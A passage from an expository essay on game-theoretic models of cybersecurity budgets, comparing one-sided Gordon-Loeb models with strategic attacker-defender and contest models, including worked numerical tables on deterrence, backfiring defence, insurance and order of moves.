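| 0.20 | $7,300 | $4,600 | $55,200 | $4,600 |
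| 0.50 | $17,900 | $23,900 | $85,600 | $23,900 |
| 0.75 | $26,700 | $71,800 | $92,800 | $71,800 |
| 0.79 | $26,400 | $89,800 | $93,600 | $89,800 |
| 0.85 | $19,900 | $134,700 | $94,700 | $0 |
| 0.90 | $0 | $213,200 | $95,700 | $0 |

If the initial vulnerability is below about 0.35, the one-sided budget is the larger of the two. The one-sided firm assumes that an attack will come however strong its defences are, so it keeps reducing a vulnerability that is already low enough to deter a rational attacker. The firm in the first row doesn't need to spend anything, because attacking it is unprofitable from the start.

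Between 0.35 and about 0.80, the two-sided budget is larger, and the gap widens quickly. At 0.79 it is 3.4 times the one-sided budget. Then, at a vulnerability of 0.797, the best budget drops from about $93,700 to zero, because deterrence has become more expensive than the loss it would prevent. (If the attacker can only make whole attempts, the drop comes at about 0.805 instead.)

The one-sided budget also falls to zero for very exposed firms, but gradually, from a peak of about $27,000 to nothing at a vulnerability of 0.89. With a strategic attacker, the firm just below the cutoff should spend the most.

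The cutoff also depends on the size of the stakes, even when R is unchanged. Suppose both L and G are $1 million instead of $100,000. R is still 10,000, but a firm with a vulnerability of 0.85 should now spend enough to deter the attacker. Deterrence costs it $274,000, about twice as much as before, but its expected loss without spending is more than ten times larger. Under Class II, deterrence is easier to afford when both sides have a lot at stake.

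Ebel and Mitra's other dollar example uses a Class I function with β = 1.1. The loss is still $100,000, but the prize is $70,000 and an attempt costs only $3,500, so the attacker could justify up to 20 attempts instead of 10. As vulnerability rises, they find that the firm's decision goes from "all in" to "all in or none" and then to "all in or some". Working out which option is cheaper at each point gives:

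- all in up to a vulnerability of about 0.65, where the budget reaches $95,000
- nothing from 0.65 to about 0.92
- a few hundred dollars above 0.92

The one-sided budget rises smoothly from $12,500 at a vulnerability of 0.50 to $20,600 at 0.95. The two-sided budget is $73,000 at 0.50.

The 2022 version by Ebel and Mitra has an extra interval, between vulnerabilities of roughly 0.58 and 0.59, in which the choice is "all in or some". This doesn't change the budget, because deterrence is about $8,000 cheaper than the alternative there. The final interval doesn't matter much either, since at a vulnerability of 0.95 the firm should spend about $220, which lowers its total cost by about $16 out of $98,000.

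### How seriously to take the jumps

The firm's total cost doesn't jump where its best budget does. At a vulnerability of 0.79 in the Class II example, the total cost is $89,800 if the firm spends enough to deter the attacker and $93,600 if it spends nothing, so a firm near the cutoff loses very little by choosing the wrong one. It loses much more by spending half the price of deterrence, which brings its total cost to around $114,000.

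Aiming for deterrence and falling short is also risky. If the firm budgets $80,000 instead of the $89,800 that deterrence requires, its total cost is $101,700, which is more than if it had budgeted nothing. Near the threshold, each dollar of shortfall adds a net $1.48 to the firm's total cost, while each dollar of excess adds $1. So a firm that decides on deterrence but isn't sure of the exact amount needed has a reason to spend a little extra.

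The jumps also depend on how defence works. Majumdar and Chavan find the same three kinds of decision but no hump and no jumps. In their model, the defender pays to discover weaknesses faster than the attacker does. Each increase in the rate of discovery lowers the attacker's chance of success by less than the previous one, even after the attacker has adjusted its effort. The total cost curve is therefore convex, so it has a single lowest point or flat stretch, and a firm can find the best budget by adjusting its spending in small steps.

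Majumdar and Chavan use an illustrative case in which the defender starts with a discovery rate of 1 and needs a rate of 4 to deter attacks. If the speed of repair after a break-in is fixed, the best decision depends on the price of raising the discovery rate by one unit:

- At a price of 2 or more, the defender buys nothing, and the attacker succeeds half the time.
- At a price of 1 or less, it pays for full deterrence.
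- In between, it pays for some extra discovery, and the amount rises smoothly as the price falls.

At a price of 1.5, for example, the best discovery rate is 1.78, which reduces the attacker's chance of success to one third. The defender's total cost is 3.83, compared with 4.00 if it does nothing. Deterrence would cost 4.50, more than the whole loss it would prevent.

Their defender can also pay for faster repair, which reduces the harm from a successful attack and makes the attack less rewarding. If faster repair costs 2 per unit, the best plan is to spend 0.13 on discovery and 1.27 on repair. The attacker still succeeds one third of the time, but the total cost falls to 3.03. Ebel and Mitra's defender doesn't have this option, since a breach always costs it L. Some of what it spends on preventing breaches might therefore be better spent on recovering from them.

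Ebel and Mitra's model has no jumps either if β is below 1 in Class I. The big jumps come from breach functions whose returns to defence increase as the firm gets closer to deterrence.

### Why the 37% rule fails

Gordon and Loeb's ceiling of 37% of the expected loss does not hold when the attacker responds. In the worked example, the firm spends 6.88, which is 92% of the one-sided expected loss of 7.5 and 74% of the expected loss of 9.28 from an attacker who responds. In the Class II dollar example, the budget just below the cutoff is $93,700, or 118% of the one-sided expected loss.

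Ebel and Mitra's breach functions are log-convex, so the rule would hold for them in a one-sided model. It fails here because the firm's best budget depends on the breach probability after the attacker has responded, rather than on vulnerability itself, and that probability is not log-convex in spending.

In the worked example, the first unit of defence reduces the breach probability by 15%, from 0.93 to 0.79. The last 0.88 units reduce it from 0.12 to zero, because a strategic attacker gives up at a finite level of defence. A finite budget can therefore eliminate the risk even though some vulnerability remains.

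This makes the problem very similar to Willemson's one-sided examples, in which the best budget approaches 100% of the expected loss as the curve falling to zero gets closer to a straight line. In the worked example, the attacker's response makes the curve almost straight.

The firm should still never spend more than L · T\*(v), its average loss if it does nothing, but this ceiling is much higher than before. For an exposed firm facing a cheap attack, T\*(v) is close to 1, so Ebel and Mitra conclude that a rational firm may invest nearly as much as its whole potential loss L. It would do this only if deterrence cost just under that amount. Many firms can deter attackers for much less, and others can't afford to deter them at all.

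### Do one-sided models really underestimate spending?

Ebel and Mitra conclude that one-sided budgets are generally too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the one-sided firm faces a single attempt and the two-sided firm can face several. A firm that expects more attempts might spend more even if the attacker never reacted to its defences.

One way to separate the two effects is to give the one-sided firm a fixed number of attempts. For the worked example, the best budgets are:

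| Attacker's behaviour | Best defensive budget |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt, whatever the defence | 1.74 |
| 1.9 attempts, whatever the defence | 2.37 |
| 3.68 attempts, whatever the defence | 2.97 |
| 5 attempts, whatever the defence | 3.08 |
| 10 attempts, whatever the defence | 0 |
| Responds to the defence | 6.88 |

The attacker makes 1.9 attempts if the firm adds no defence, and never makes more than 3.68. Fixing the number at 1.9 closes only 12% of the gap between the budgets of 1.74 and 6.88, and fixing it at 3.68 closes 24%. No fixed number of attempts raises the best budget above about 3.1. If the attacker makes ten attempts no matter what, the firm should give up, because it can't afford to make all ten likely to fail.

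So most of the gap comes from deterrence. The firm spends 6.88 because spending that much makes the attacker stop. If an equally capable attacker would keep attacking regardless, the firm's best budget would be smaller.

A second problem with the comparison is that v is the probability of a breach in the one-sided model, but the probability that a single attempt succeeds in the two-sided model, where the attacker can try again. The same value of v therefore describes a riskier situation in the two-sided model. With v = 0.75, the firm in the worked example starts with a breach probability of 0.93 in that model.

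Suppose the firm got its figure of 0.75 from records of how often similar firms with no added defence were breached. If the attackers in those records chose their effort as Ebel and Mitra assume, a breach probability of 0.75 corresponds to a vulnerability of only 0.33 per attempt. Deterrence then costs 2.46, only 41% more than the one-sided budget of 1.74.

In the Class II dollar example, the same correction can reverse the result. A firm that starts with a breach probability of 0.50 has a one-sided budget of $17,900. Its matching vulnerability per attempt is 0.18, and it can deter the attacker for $3,800. A firm that starts with a breach probability of 0.90 has a one-sided budget of zero and a two-sided budget of $41,300.

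Ebel and Mitra's conclusion is therefore most reliable for a firm that has measured its vulnerability per attempt, for example by hiring testers to try to break in. Breach records already reflect some of the attacker's persistence, so a firm that uses them to estimate the vulnerability per attempt in a two-sided model will count that persistence twice.

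## Why the attacker's response leaves the defender worse off

In the worked example, the lowest total expected cost the firm can reach is 6.88. If the attacker made 1.9 attempts whatever the firm did, the firm could get its cost down to 6.17. So the attacker's freedom to respond does hurt this firm. But "the response hurts the defender" can mean at least four things:

1. At a given level of defence, the expected loss is higher than it would be if attack effort were fixed.
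2. Each unit of defence reduces the expected loss by less, because the attacker partly makes up for it.
3. Over some range, extra spending raises the total expected cost.
4. Over some range, extra spending raises the expected loss itself.

Only the last of these means that defence backfires, because the others can all be true of a firm that gets safer with every dollar it spends.

### Half the benefit disappears

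Suppose the firm uses the one-sided budget of 1.74, which reduces its vulnerability from 0.75 to 0.27.

| Case | Attempts | Breach probability | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added defence | 1.9 | 0.93 | 9.3 |
| Spends 1.74, as the one-sided plan imagines it | 1 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Spends 1.74, attack effort stays the same | 1.9 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Spends 1.74, attacker responds | 3.6 | 0.69 | 6.9 |

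If the attacker's effort had stayed fixed, the defender's spending would have cut the breach probability by 47 percentage points. Because the attacker nearly doubles its attempts in response, the actual cut is 24 points, about half as much.

Under the one-sided plan, the defender expects a loss of 2.7, but the actual expected loss is 6.9. The attacker's response accounts for 2.3 of the difference, and the plan's assumption of a single attempt accounts for 1.8.

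The first claim fails at high levels of defence, because the attacker can also reduce its effort. When the firm spends about 5.3, the attacker makes 1.9 attempts again, and above that level of spending the attacker's response helps the firm. If the firm spends enough to deter the attacker, there are no attacks, whereas an attacker that always made 1.9 attempts would still sometimes get in.

### Direct and indirect effects

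Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, split the effect of defence into two parts. In the notation used here, with y\* for the attacker's best response,

dT/dz = ∂T/∂z + (∂T/∂y) · (dy\*/dz)

The first term, the *direct effect*, is always negative because more defence makes a given amount of attack effort less likely to succeed. The second, the *indirect effect*, comes from the change in attack effort and can be positive or negative. A defender who ignores the indirect effect will overestimate the value of defence when more defence increases attack effort and underestimate it when more defence reduces attack effort.

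Here are the two effects for the worked example, in percentage points of breach probability per unit of spending at the margin:

| Spending so far | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −41.0 | +25.4 | −15.6 |
| 1.74 | −15.6 | +2.2 | −13.4 |
| 2.15 | −13.4 | 0 | −13.4 |
| 4 | −6.5 | −6.9 | −13.4 |
| 6 | −1.7 | −11.7 | −13.3 |

As the firm spends more, the direct effect shrinks quickly because of diminishing returns. But the indirect effect rises by almost the same amount, so the net effect hardly changes. At first, the spending mostly makes the firm more resistant to attacks, though the attacker's response offsets some of that gain. By the end, it mostly helps by making the attacker less interested in attacking.

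In the model by Ebel and Mitra, the ratio of the net effect to the direct effect has a simple form:

net effect / direct effect = 1 / ln(Gh/c) = 1 / (−ln(1 − T\*))

When the attacker succeeds 93% of the time, the ratio is 0.38, so the next unit of defence achieves only 38% of what it would against fixed effort. The ratio reaches 1 when the breach probability is 63%, which is also where attack effort peaks, and is about 2 at a spending level of 4. The second claim is therefore true only of a badly exposed firm, because each unit of defence does more for a well-defended firm than the direct effect suggests.

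### What makes attack effort rise

Zhuang and Bier wrote about terrorism, but their test for whether attack effort rises with defence applies to any attacker of this kind. Effort rises if more defence makes an additional unit of attack effort more productive, and falls if it makes that unit less productive. In calculus terms, the change in effort has the same sign as the cross derivative of the success probability with respect to effort and defence.

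Defence makes attack effort more productive when the attacker was already close to certain of success, as in the worked example.

In one of their examples, the probability of damage is

P = a / [10(a + d + 1)]

where a is attack effort, d is defensive spending, and the 1 is the security the target had to begin with. (These letters are theirs, so d is not a unit cost here.) The attacker succeeds at most 10% of the time, however hard it tries. Effort costs 1 per unit. What the attacker does depends on how much it values success:

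- If the value is 10 or less, it never attacks.
- Between 10 and 40, it attacks an undefended target, and any defence reduces its effort.
- Above 40, its effort first rises with defence and then falls to zero.

An attacker that values success at 500 exerts effort of 6.1 against an undefended target. Its effort rises to 12.5 when the defender spends 11.5, then falls to zero when the defender spends 49. The probability of damage falls throughout, from 8.6% with no defense to 5.0% when the defender spends 11.5 and zero at 49. If the attacker's effort had stayed at 6.1, spending 11.5 would have reduced the probability to 3.3%.

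If the defender also stands to lose 500, its best budget is 11.5, the same amount that attracts the heaviest attack. Its total cost is then 36.5. Spending 49 would deter the attacker completely, but would raise the total cost to 49. A surge in attacks after a security upgrade is therefore weak evidence that the upgrade was a mistake. To judge the upgrade, the defender needs to know how many of the attacks succeed.

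Zhuang and Bier also consider the case where the attacker's costs rise with the square of its effort. The attacker's effort may again rise before it falls but, as with the quadratic costs described earlier, it never quite reaches zero.

### When spending raises the total cost

The third claim compares what defence saves with what it costs. The hump in the Class II dollar example shows the difference for the firm with a vulnerability of 0.79. The first $50,000 of spending lowers the expected loss by only $29,500, so the firm is safer but has spent more than it saved.

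The attacker's response can turn a good purchase into a bad one. If the attacker had kept to its original 1.8 attempts, the one-sided budget of $26,400 would have reduced this firm's total cost from $93,600 to $88,500, instead of raising it to $108,300.

But a persistent attacker can make total cost rise and then fall as spending increases, even without responding to the defence, so this pattern doesn't prove that the attacker is responding. Suppose the firm from the worked example faces a loss of 20 and the attacker makes ten attempts no matter what. The total cost is 20 with no spending, 20.9 after spending 1.5, and 19.5 after spending 6.7. The first purchases are wasted because an attacker who makes ten attempts would get through anyway.

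### Why expected loss falls in the Ebel-Mitra model

In the 2022 version of their paper, Ebel and Mitra say that expected loss may rise with defensive effort, but in their model only the total expected cost can rise. T\* always rises with vulnerability, so it always falls as defence improves. They may have meant the total cost, because elsewhere they use "net expected financial loss" for the sum of the loss and the spending. The remark isn't in the main text of the 2023 version.

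There is a more general reason for the result, and it doesn't depend on their formula for T. Instead of choosing effort, think of the attacker as choosing a probability of success p and paying for it. Let C(p, z) be the lowest cost of reaching p against a defence of z. The attacker maximises

G·p − C(p, z)

The attacker keeps raising its chance of success, p, as long as another percentage point is worth more than it costs. If defence makes every further point more expensive, the attacker stops at the same p or a lower one, though it may put in more effort to get there.

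So, with one target and a fixed prize, the breach probability p can't rise if defence raises the attacker's marginal cost of success. The argument doesn't require smooth curves. Suppose the attacker chose a higher p after the defence improved. The increase must then be worth its cost. But the same increase would have cost less before the defence improved, so the attacker would already have chosen the higher p.

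In the Ebel-Mitra model, the attacker's marginal cost of success is c/[(1 − p)h], which rises as defence lowers h. In the worked example, raising the chance of success from 80% to 81% costs the attacker about 0.04 if the firm has added no defence and about 0.16 if it has spent 1.74 on defence. The prize is 10, so the extra percentage point is worth 0.10, and the attacker pays for it only in the first case.

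The model by Majumdar and Chavan passes the same test. To keep the same chance of success, their attacker must search faster in proportion to the defender, so when the defender discovers vulnerabilities faster, each percentage point of that chance takes more effort. Faster repair makes each point worth less to the attacker. They prove that neither faster discovery nor faster repair ever increases the probability of a compromise or its expected duration, even when the attacker's effort rises.

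### When defence does backfire

A defence fails the test if it makes a moderate chance of success expensive but leaves the price of near-certain success unchanged. Suppose an attacker after a prize worth 10 can make one attempt, using one of two methods. A phishing campaign costs 1 and works half the time, for an expected profit of 4. An unreported software flaw costs 6 and works 95% of the time, for an expected profit of 3.5, so the attacker chooses phishing.

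The firm now trains its staff, which cuts the phishing campaign's chance of success to 30%. Phishing is now worth 2 to the attacker, so the attacker buys the flaw instead, and the probability of a breach rises from 50% to 95%. Before the training, the attacker could get a 50% chance by phishing and would have had to spend 5 more to raise it to 95%. Now the flaw is the only way to get even a 50% chance, and buying it gives the attacker a 95% chance at no further cost.

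The attacker is worse off too, with its profit dropping from 4 to 3.5. In general, a defence that makes none of the attacker's options more rewarding can't raise the profit from its best option. Defence can therefore leave the defender worse off only if the attacker's profit differs from the defender's loss. In the phishing example, they differ by the attacker's own costs, which rise with the damage it does. In Danskin's weapons problem, the attacker has a fixed force and wants only to do as much damage as possible, so its gain equals the defender's loss and more defence can never increase the damage.

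The gap can also come from the two sides valuing a breach differently. Suppose a firm has two ways in, and attacks cost nothing and always succeed unless the firm hardens the route. The first route leads to customer records, which are worth 10 to the attacker and cost the firm 10 if stolen. The second leads to the factory's control system. Shutting that down earns the attacker a ransom of 9 but costs the firm 30. If the firm hardens neither route, the attacker goes for the records and the firm loses 10.

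If the firm hardens the first route a little, its expected loss falls. But once the chance of success there drops below 90%, the records are worth less than 9 to the attacker, so it switches to the factory. The firm's expected loss then jumps from 9 to 30. The number of breaches hasn't gone up by much, but each one is far more damaging.

This firm should start with the factory, although nobody is attacking it. If it first halves the chance of success on that route, the ransom there is worth only 4.5 on average. The firm can then reduce the chance of success on the first route to 45% before the attacker wants to switch, at which point its expected loss is 4.5. Incident reports would show no return on the money spent on the factory, since there were no incidents there before or after, but that money lets the firm strengthen the first route without driving the attacker to the factory.

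I find this case more worrying in practice than the arms race. Firms often strengthen their defenses on whichever route attackers used last, and the loss per breach differs a lot between a copied database and a stopped production line. It therefore matters whether the attacker's next-best option would cost the firm more than the one the attacker uses now.

### Attackers compared with hurricanes

Zhuang and Bier studied the attacker's response because, after the attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the American government had to divide its spending between terrorism and natural disasters. Money spent on a levee has only a direct effect, because storms don't respond to it. Money spent on protection against an attack also has an indirect effect through the attacker's response, which can add to the direct effect or reduce it.

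If the defender spends on both threats, the last dollar spent on each should reduce expected harm by the same amount, after accounting for how the attacker responds to extra defence. Accounting for that response favours levees if the attacker tries harder, and defence against attack if the attacker loses interest.

If each extra dollar is equally hard to spare, the government should protect against natural disasters until more protection isn't worth the money, whatever terrorists do. But if money gets tighter as total spending rises, spending on one kind of protection affects how much the government should spend on the other. In one of Zhuang and Bier's numerical examples of this second case, a government with a single target spends about 1 on protecting it from terrorists and nothing on protecting it from disasters. When they add a second target that the attacker values thirty times as much,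 the attacker ignores the first target, and the government protects that one only against disasters.

They suggest that the Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism. They base this mainly on attackers switching between many targets, not on attackers increasing their effort against one. Because the inputs are hard to estimate, they present their results as qualitative.

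Some measures protect against both deliberate attacks and natural disasters. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) includes them among the government's options. For a firm, the equivalent might be an offline backup, which helps it recover from a ransomware attack or a fire. A criminal may respond to the backup by stealing data instead of locking it, but the backup remains just as useful after a fire.

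### Attackers and cyber-insurance

Insurance can also change how hard a firm is to attack. *To insure or not to insure* (Li and Liao, 2025) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to a firm that can buy both security and insurance. The attacker chooses how likely it is to attack. The firm knows this probability and decides whether to insure, then how much to spend on security.

A firm that would lose $100 million in a breach bases its security spending on that potential loss. If an insurer covers $80 million, the firm would lose only $20 million, so it invests much less. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Li and Liao assume that the premium doesn't depend on what the firm spends on security after buying the policy, so the firm can cut that spending without paying a higher premium.

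The attacker gets the same amount whoever pays for the damage, so it prefers an insured victim with weaker defences. But a firm that is rarely attacked won't buy insurance. Li and Liao therefore argue that the attacker should threaten the firm just enough to make it buy insurance. Threatening it more would make it spend more on security again.

In their example, attacks initially succeed 30% of the time and the insurance policy costs $7 million. The first and last rows of this table show their cases, and the middle row applies their formulas to a firm that faces the higher threat without insurance. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

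| Attack probability | Insured? | Security spending | Success rate of an attack | Attacker's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | No | 1.6 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| 40% | No | 2.9 | 0.10 | 4.1 |
| 40% | Yes | 0.4 | 0.25 | 9.8 |

Attacking twice as often would raise the attacker's gain by only 1.1, because the firm would defend itself better. The remaining 5.7 comes from the insurance. The firm's own expected loss falls to about $2 million, but the combined loss to the firm and its insurer more than triples. The firm's spending on security and insurance also rises, from 1.6 to 7.4. Most of that money went on insurance, which does not make attacks harder, so the result only resembles defence backfiring.

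The mechanism is plausible, but I doubt that the attacker could use it in the way Li and Liao describe. In their model, a firm buys insurance if the expected payout exceeds the premium. At an attack probability of 40%, the expected payout is $7.9 million, but it is that high only because the insured firm has cut its security. The insured firm pays an average of $9.3 million for the premium, security and its share of the losses, compared with $7.0 million if it had no insurance. A risk-neutral firm should therefore turn the policy down, though a risk-averse one might still buy it. Li and Liao do argue that risk aversion makes firms more willing to buy insurance.

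The idea of threatening the firm just enough also has a problem. By Li and Liao's formulas, the firm starts to insure at an attack probability of about 31%, where the attacker's expected gain is $8.8 million. That gain would rise to $14.9 million if the attacker were certain to attack. The firm spends more on security as the threat grows, but not enough to cancel the extra attacks. The attacker would stop at the threshold only if attacks were expensive, and the example leaves out their cost. Li and Liao acknowledge that the net change beyond the threshold is ambiguous.

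The attacker also needs to know whether the firm is insured and what terms it was offered, so Li and Liao advise firms to keep their coverage secret. They note that a government could stop the attacker from influencing whether firms insure by banning cyber-insurance or making it compulsory, though compulsory insurance would still give firms less reason to invest in security. Their most direct remedy is for the insurer to lower the premium when the firm adds security. A large enough discount would restore the firm's security spending to its level without insurance, and the attacker would gain nothing from the policy.

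## Contests of spending, and the effect of moving first

Ebel and Mitra build the breach probability up from individual attempts. Another large family of two-sided models skips the attempts and looks only at how much effort each side makes relative to the other. Economists call these models *contests*, and the formula that turns the two efforts into a probability of winning is a *contest success function*. The most common one is the *ratio form*:

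breach probability = A/(A + D)

where A is attack effort and D is defence effort, with unit costs c and d as before. It works like a lottery in which the attacker holds A tickets, the defender holds D, and somebody draws one. If the defender holds three quarters of the tickets, the attacker gets in a quarter of the time.

### Where the ratio form comes from

Gordon Tullock used this formula in his 1980 essay *Efficient rent-seeking*. Rent-seeking means spending money to win a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, instead of producing something. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns have the same structure, because each side's effort works against the other's.

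The formula is useful for security partly because it describes a race. Suppose an attacker and a defender both search for the same software flaw, and each finds it at random at a rate equal to its effort. The attacker then finds it first with probability A/(A + D). Majumdar and Chavan's model has this structure when the speed of repair is fixed. Patent races also have it if the firms don't discount the future much, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain in *Contest functions*.

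Another reason is that the formula follows from a few general conditions. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked these out for contests with any number of players, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the list:

- Anyone who makes some effort has some chance of winning.
- More effort raises a player's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
- Only the efforts matter, not who makes them.
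- The result of a contest within a group doesn't depend on the efforts of anyone outside it.
- If one player drops out, the chances of the others stay in the same proportion.

Together these imply that each player's chance is f(own effort) divided by the sum of f over all players, for some increasing function f. If the chances also don't depend on the units of effort, so that doubling everyone's effort leaves them unchanged, then f must be a power of effort. The formula above is the case where the exponent is 1.

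This support is weaker for security than it looks. The last two conditions have no effect when there is only one attacker and one defender, and without them other formulas qualify. In one of Corchón's examples, the side with less effort has a chance of winning equal to half the ratio of its effort to the other side's. If the defender makes twice as much effort as the attacker, the attacker succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 33% under the ratio form. The third condition is also doubtful, because it means that an attacker who matches the defender's effort always has an even chance. Giving one side's effort more weight easily fixes this, and has the same effect on the results below as making that side's effort cheaper.

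The formula is probably popular mainly because it is easy to solve. *A review of attacker-defender games* (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) looked at 127 articles and found that most solve their models with explicit formulas. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends the ratio form for cybersecurity investment because under it more spending always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the last.

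The function A/(A + D) is linked to the one-sided models because, if attack effort A is fixed, it is one of Gordon and Loeb's Class I breach functions, with v = 1, β = 1 and α = 1/A.

### When neither side sees the other's budget

In the simultaneous game, the attacker chooses A to maximise its expected profit, G·A/(A + D) − cA. The defender chooses D to minimise its total expected cost, L·A/(A + D) + dD. Each side stops when its last unit of effort is worth exactly what it costs:

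- Attacker: G · D/(A + D)² = c
- Defender: L · A/(A + D)² = d

Dividing one equation by the other removes the squared term and leaves

D/A = (L/d)/(G/c) = R

so the two efforts are in the same proportion as the two sides' stakes per unit cost. The rest follows by substitution:

- Breach probability = 1/(1 + R)
- Defensive spending = L · R/(1 + R)²
- Attack spending = G · R/(1 + R)²

Each side spends the same share of its own stake. The share is largest when R = 1, where it is 25%, and falls as the contest becomes more lopsided in either direction. This is because a defender with a very low R faces so much attack effort that its spending makes little difference, while one with a very high R faces so little that there isn't much left to prevent.

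The defender's spending in this game equals R/(1 + R) of the expected loss that remains, which is more than 37% once R exceeds about 0.58. This is consistent with Gordon and Loeb's rule, because their ceiling is a share of the expected loss without any spending. In the ratio form, an undefended firm is certain to be breached, so that loss is L, and the defender never spends more than 25% of it, the same limit as for any Class I function with β = 1. When neither side can influence the other's choice, the defender in effect solves a one-sided problem, though it has to predict A correctly.

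### One firm and two hackers

Kjell Hausken, who also tested the Gordon-Loeb ceiling, brought this kind of contest into cybersecurity with several co-authors. Ghose and Hausken (2006), in *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Attackers*, consider a firm that defends an asset against two identical hackers. All three choose their effort at the same time, and each gets a share of the asset equal to its share of the total effort.

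In the paper's numerical example, the asset is worth 10, and a unit of effort costs the firm 0.5 and each hacker 1. The firm spends 2.4 on defence and keeps 60% of the asset. If it faced only one of the hackers, it would spend 2.2 and keep 67%.

A second hacker can also make the firm give up defending the asset. With one hacker, the firm always spends something, however low R is, but with two it spends nothing once its unit cost is more than twice theirs. This happens because the hackers compete with each other as well as with the firm. Even if the firm does nothing, they spend so much fighting over the asset that the firm's first unit of defence would return less than it costs. Such competition is realistic if the hackers are after money that only one of them can have, but less so if they are after a customer database, because each can take a complete copy.

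The hackers can also tell each other about the firm's weaknesses. A tip strengthens the other hacker's attack, but the two are rivals for the same asset, so each would rather receive tips than give them. Ghose and Hausken also assume that two hackers who pool what they know learn more than either knew alone, and this joint benefit makes some sharing worthwhile.

In the model's solution, hackers spend less on their own attacks when sharing becomes more effective, and the total strength of the attack stays the same because it depends only on the asset's value and the unit costs. The firm's budget and losses don't change either, leaving aside any cost to the firm if the shared information leaks more widely.

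Ghose and Hausken also find that the hackers' investment first rises and then falls as defence gets more expensive for the firm. They say it falls because a weakly defended firm takes little effort to attack. By their formulas, though, the total strength of the attack keeps rising until the firm gives up. Only the part the hackers pay for falls, because they rely more and more on shared information. A firm that measured the threat by the hackers' spending would therefore wrongly conclude that the threat was shrinking.

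### When the defender commits first

Now suppose the defender chooses D first and the attacker sees it. The attacker's condition from the simultaneous game still holds, and solving it for A gives its best response:

A = √(GD/c) − D

as long as D is below G/c. At G/c or above, even the first bit of attack effort costs more than it earns, so the attacker stays away. G/c is therefore the defensive effort needed for deterrence in this model, and it costs dG/c, or L/R.

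Putting the best response into the ratio form gives a breach probability of 1 − √(cD/G). The defender's total expected cost is then

L · [1 − √(cD/G)] + dD

which is lowest when the defender spends L·R/4. This budget leaves a breach probability of 1 − R/2. When R reaches 2, the breach probability reaches zero, and a defender with a higher R just pays the price of deterrence, L/R.

The table compares the two games for a loss of 100:

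| R | Spending, simultaneous | Breach probability | Total expected cost | Spending, defender first | Breach probability | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 0.67 | 88.9 | 12.5 | 0.75 | 87.5 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.50 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 0.50 | 75.0 |
| 1.5 | 24.0 | 0.40 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 0.25 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 0.20 | 36.0 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 |

A defender who moves first never does worse than in the simultaneous game, provided the attacker has only one best response to each budget. Zhuang and Bier prove this by noting that the defender can always choose its budget from the simultaneous game, and the attacker will respond just as it did there. But when the sides are close to evenly matched, the gain is small, even if moving first changes the budget a lot. At R = 1.5, the defender spends 56% more than in the simultaneous game and lowers its total cost by only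 2%.

At R = 4 the defender gains much more from moving first, because it can deter the attacker only by doing so. If the attacker stayed away in the simultaneous game, the defender would do better to spend nothing, but then even a tiny attack would succeed. So the simultaneous game has no equilibrium without an attack. To deter the attacker, the defender must have already spent the money and be unable to take it back when no attack comes.

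Spending falls in the last row only because L is the same in every row, so a higher R means a smaller prize or a more expensive attack. If the loss rises while everything else stays the same, neither budget falls. For example, if the price of deterrence is 25, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 increases the simultaneous budget from 16 to 23.8 and leaves the leader's budget at 25. The simultaneous budget gets closer to 25 as the loss grows but never reaches it.

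A leader can also exceed Gordon and Loeb's ceiling. It spends more than 37% of L when R is between about 1.5 and 2.7, and half of L when R is 2.

These budgets are still much lower than some of those from Ebel and Mitra's model. In the worked example, where L is 10 and R is 1, the firm should spend 2.5 under the ratio form, whatever the order of moves. In Ebel and Mitra's model it should spend 6.88, almost three times as much. The budgets differ because the models assume different links between effort and success. Returns to defence hardly diminish in Ebel and Mitra's model before the attacker quits, whereas under the ratio form the first 2.5 units halve the breach probability and removing the rest takes another 7.5.

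### Why a strong defender commits to more and a weak one to less

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, showed that the pattern in the table is fairly general. He called the player more likely to win the *favourite* and the other the *underdog*. A favourite that can commit first makes more effort than it would in the simultaneous game, while an underdog that can commit first makes less. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites in an experiment overcommitted in this way.

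As the defender spends more, the attacker's best response is to spend more too, until their spending is equal, and then to spend less. At the peak, the attacker spends 25% of the value of the prize and succeeds half the time, as in Majumdar and Chavan's model.

When R is above 1, the defender's spending in the simultaneous game is already past the level at which the attacker spends most. A defender who moves first therefore gains by spending a little more, because the attacker responds by cutting back. At R = 1.5, the defender's larger budget reduces the attacker's spending from 24% of the prize to 19%.

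When R is below 1, more defence provokes more attack, so the defender gains by spending less. At R = 0.5, it cuts its spending from 22.2 to 12.5, and the attacker's spending falls from 22% of the prize to 19%. The breach probability rises by 8 percentage points, which adds 8.3 to the expected loss, but the defender saves 9.7 in spending.

When R = 1, a small change in defence has no effect on the attacker, so moving first brings no advantage. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved that large changes don't help either, as long as each side always has diminishing returns. This holds only for two players. Nelson and Ryvkin (2024) explain in *Contests with sequential moves* that with three players, moving first helps even if they are all equal.

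It may seem that a strong defender should want to move first, but it would rather wait. Here are the results for all three orders, again for a loss of 100:

| Order of moves | Defender's total cost, R = 0.5 | Attacker's profit, R = 0.5 | Defender's total cost, R = 1.5 | Attacker's profit, R = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous | 88.9 | 44% of prize | 64.0 | 16% of prize |
| Defender first | 87.5 | 56% of prize | 62.5 | 6% of prize |
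| Attacker first | 100 | 50% of prize | 55.6 | 17% of prize |

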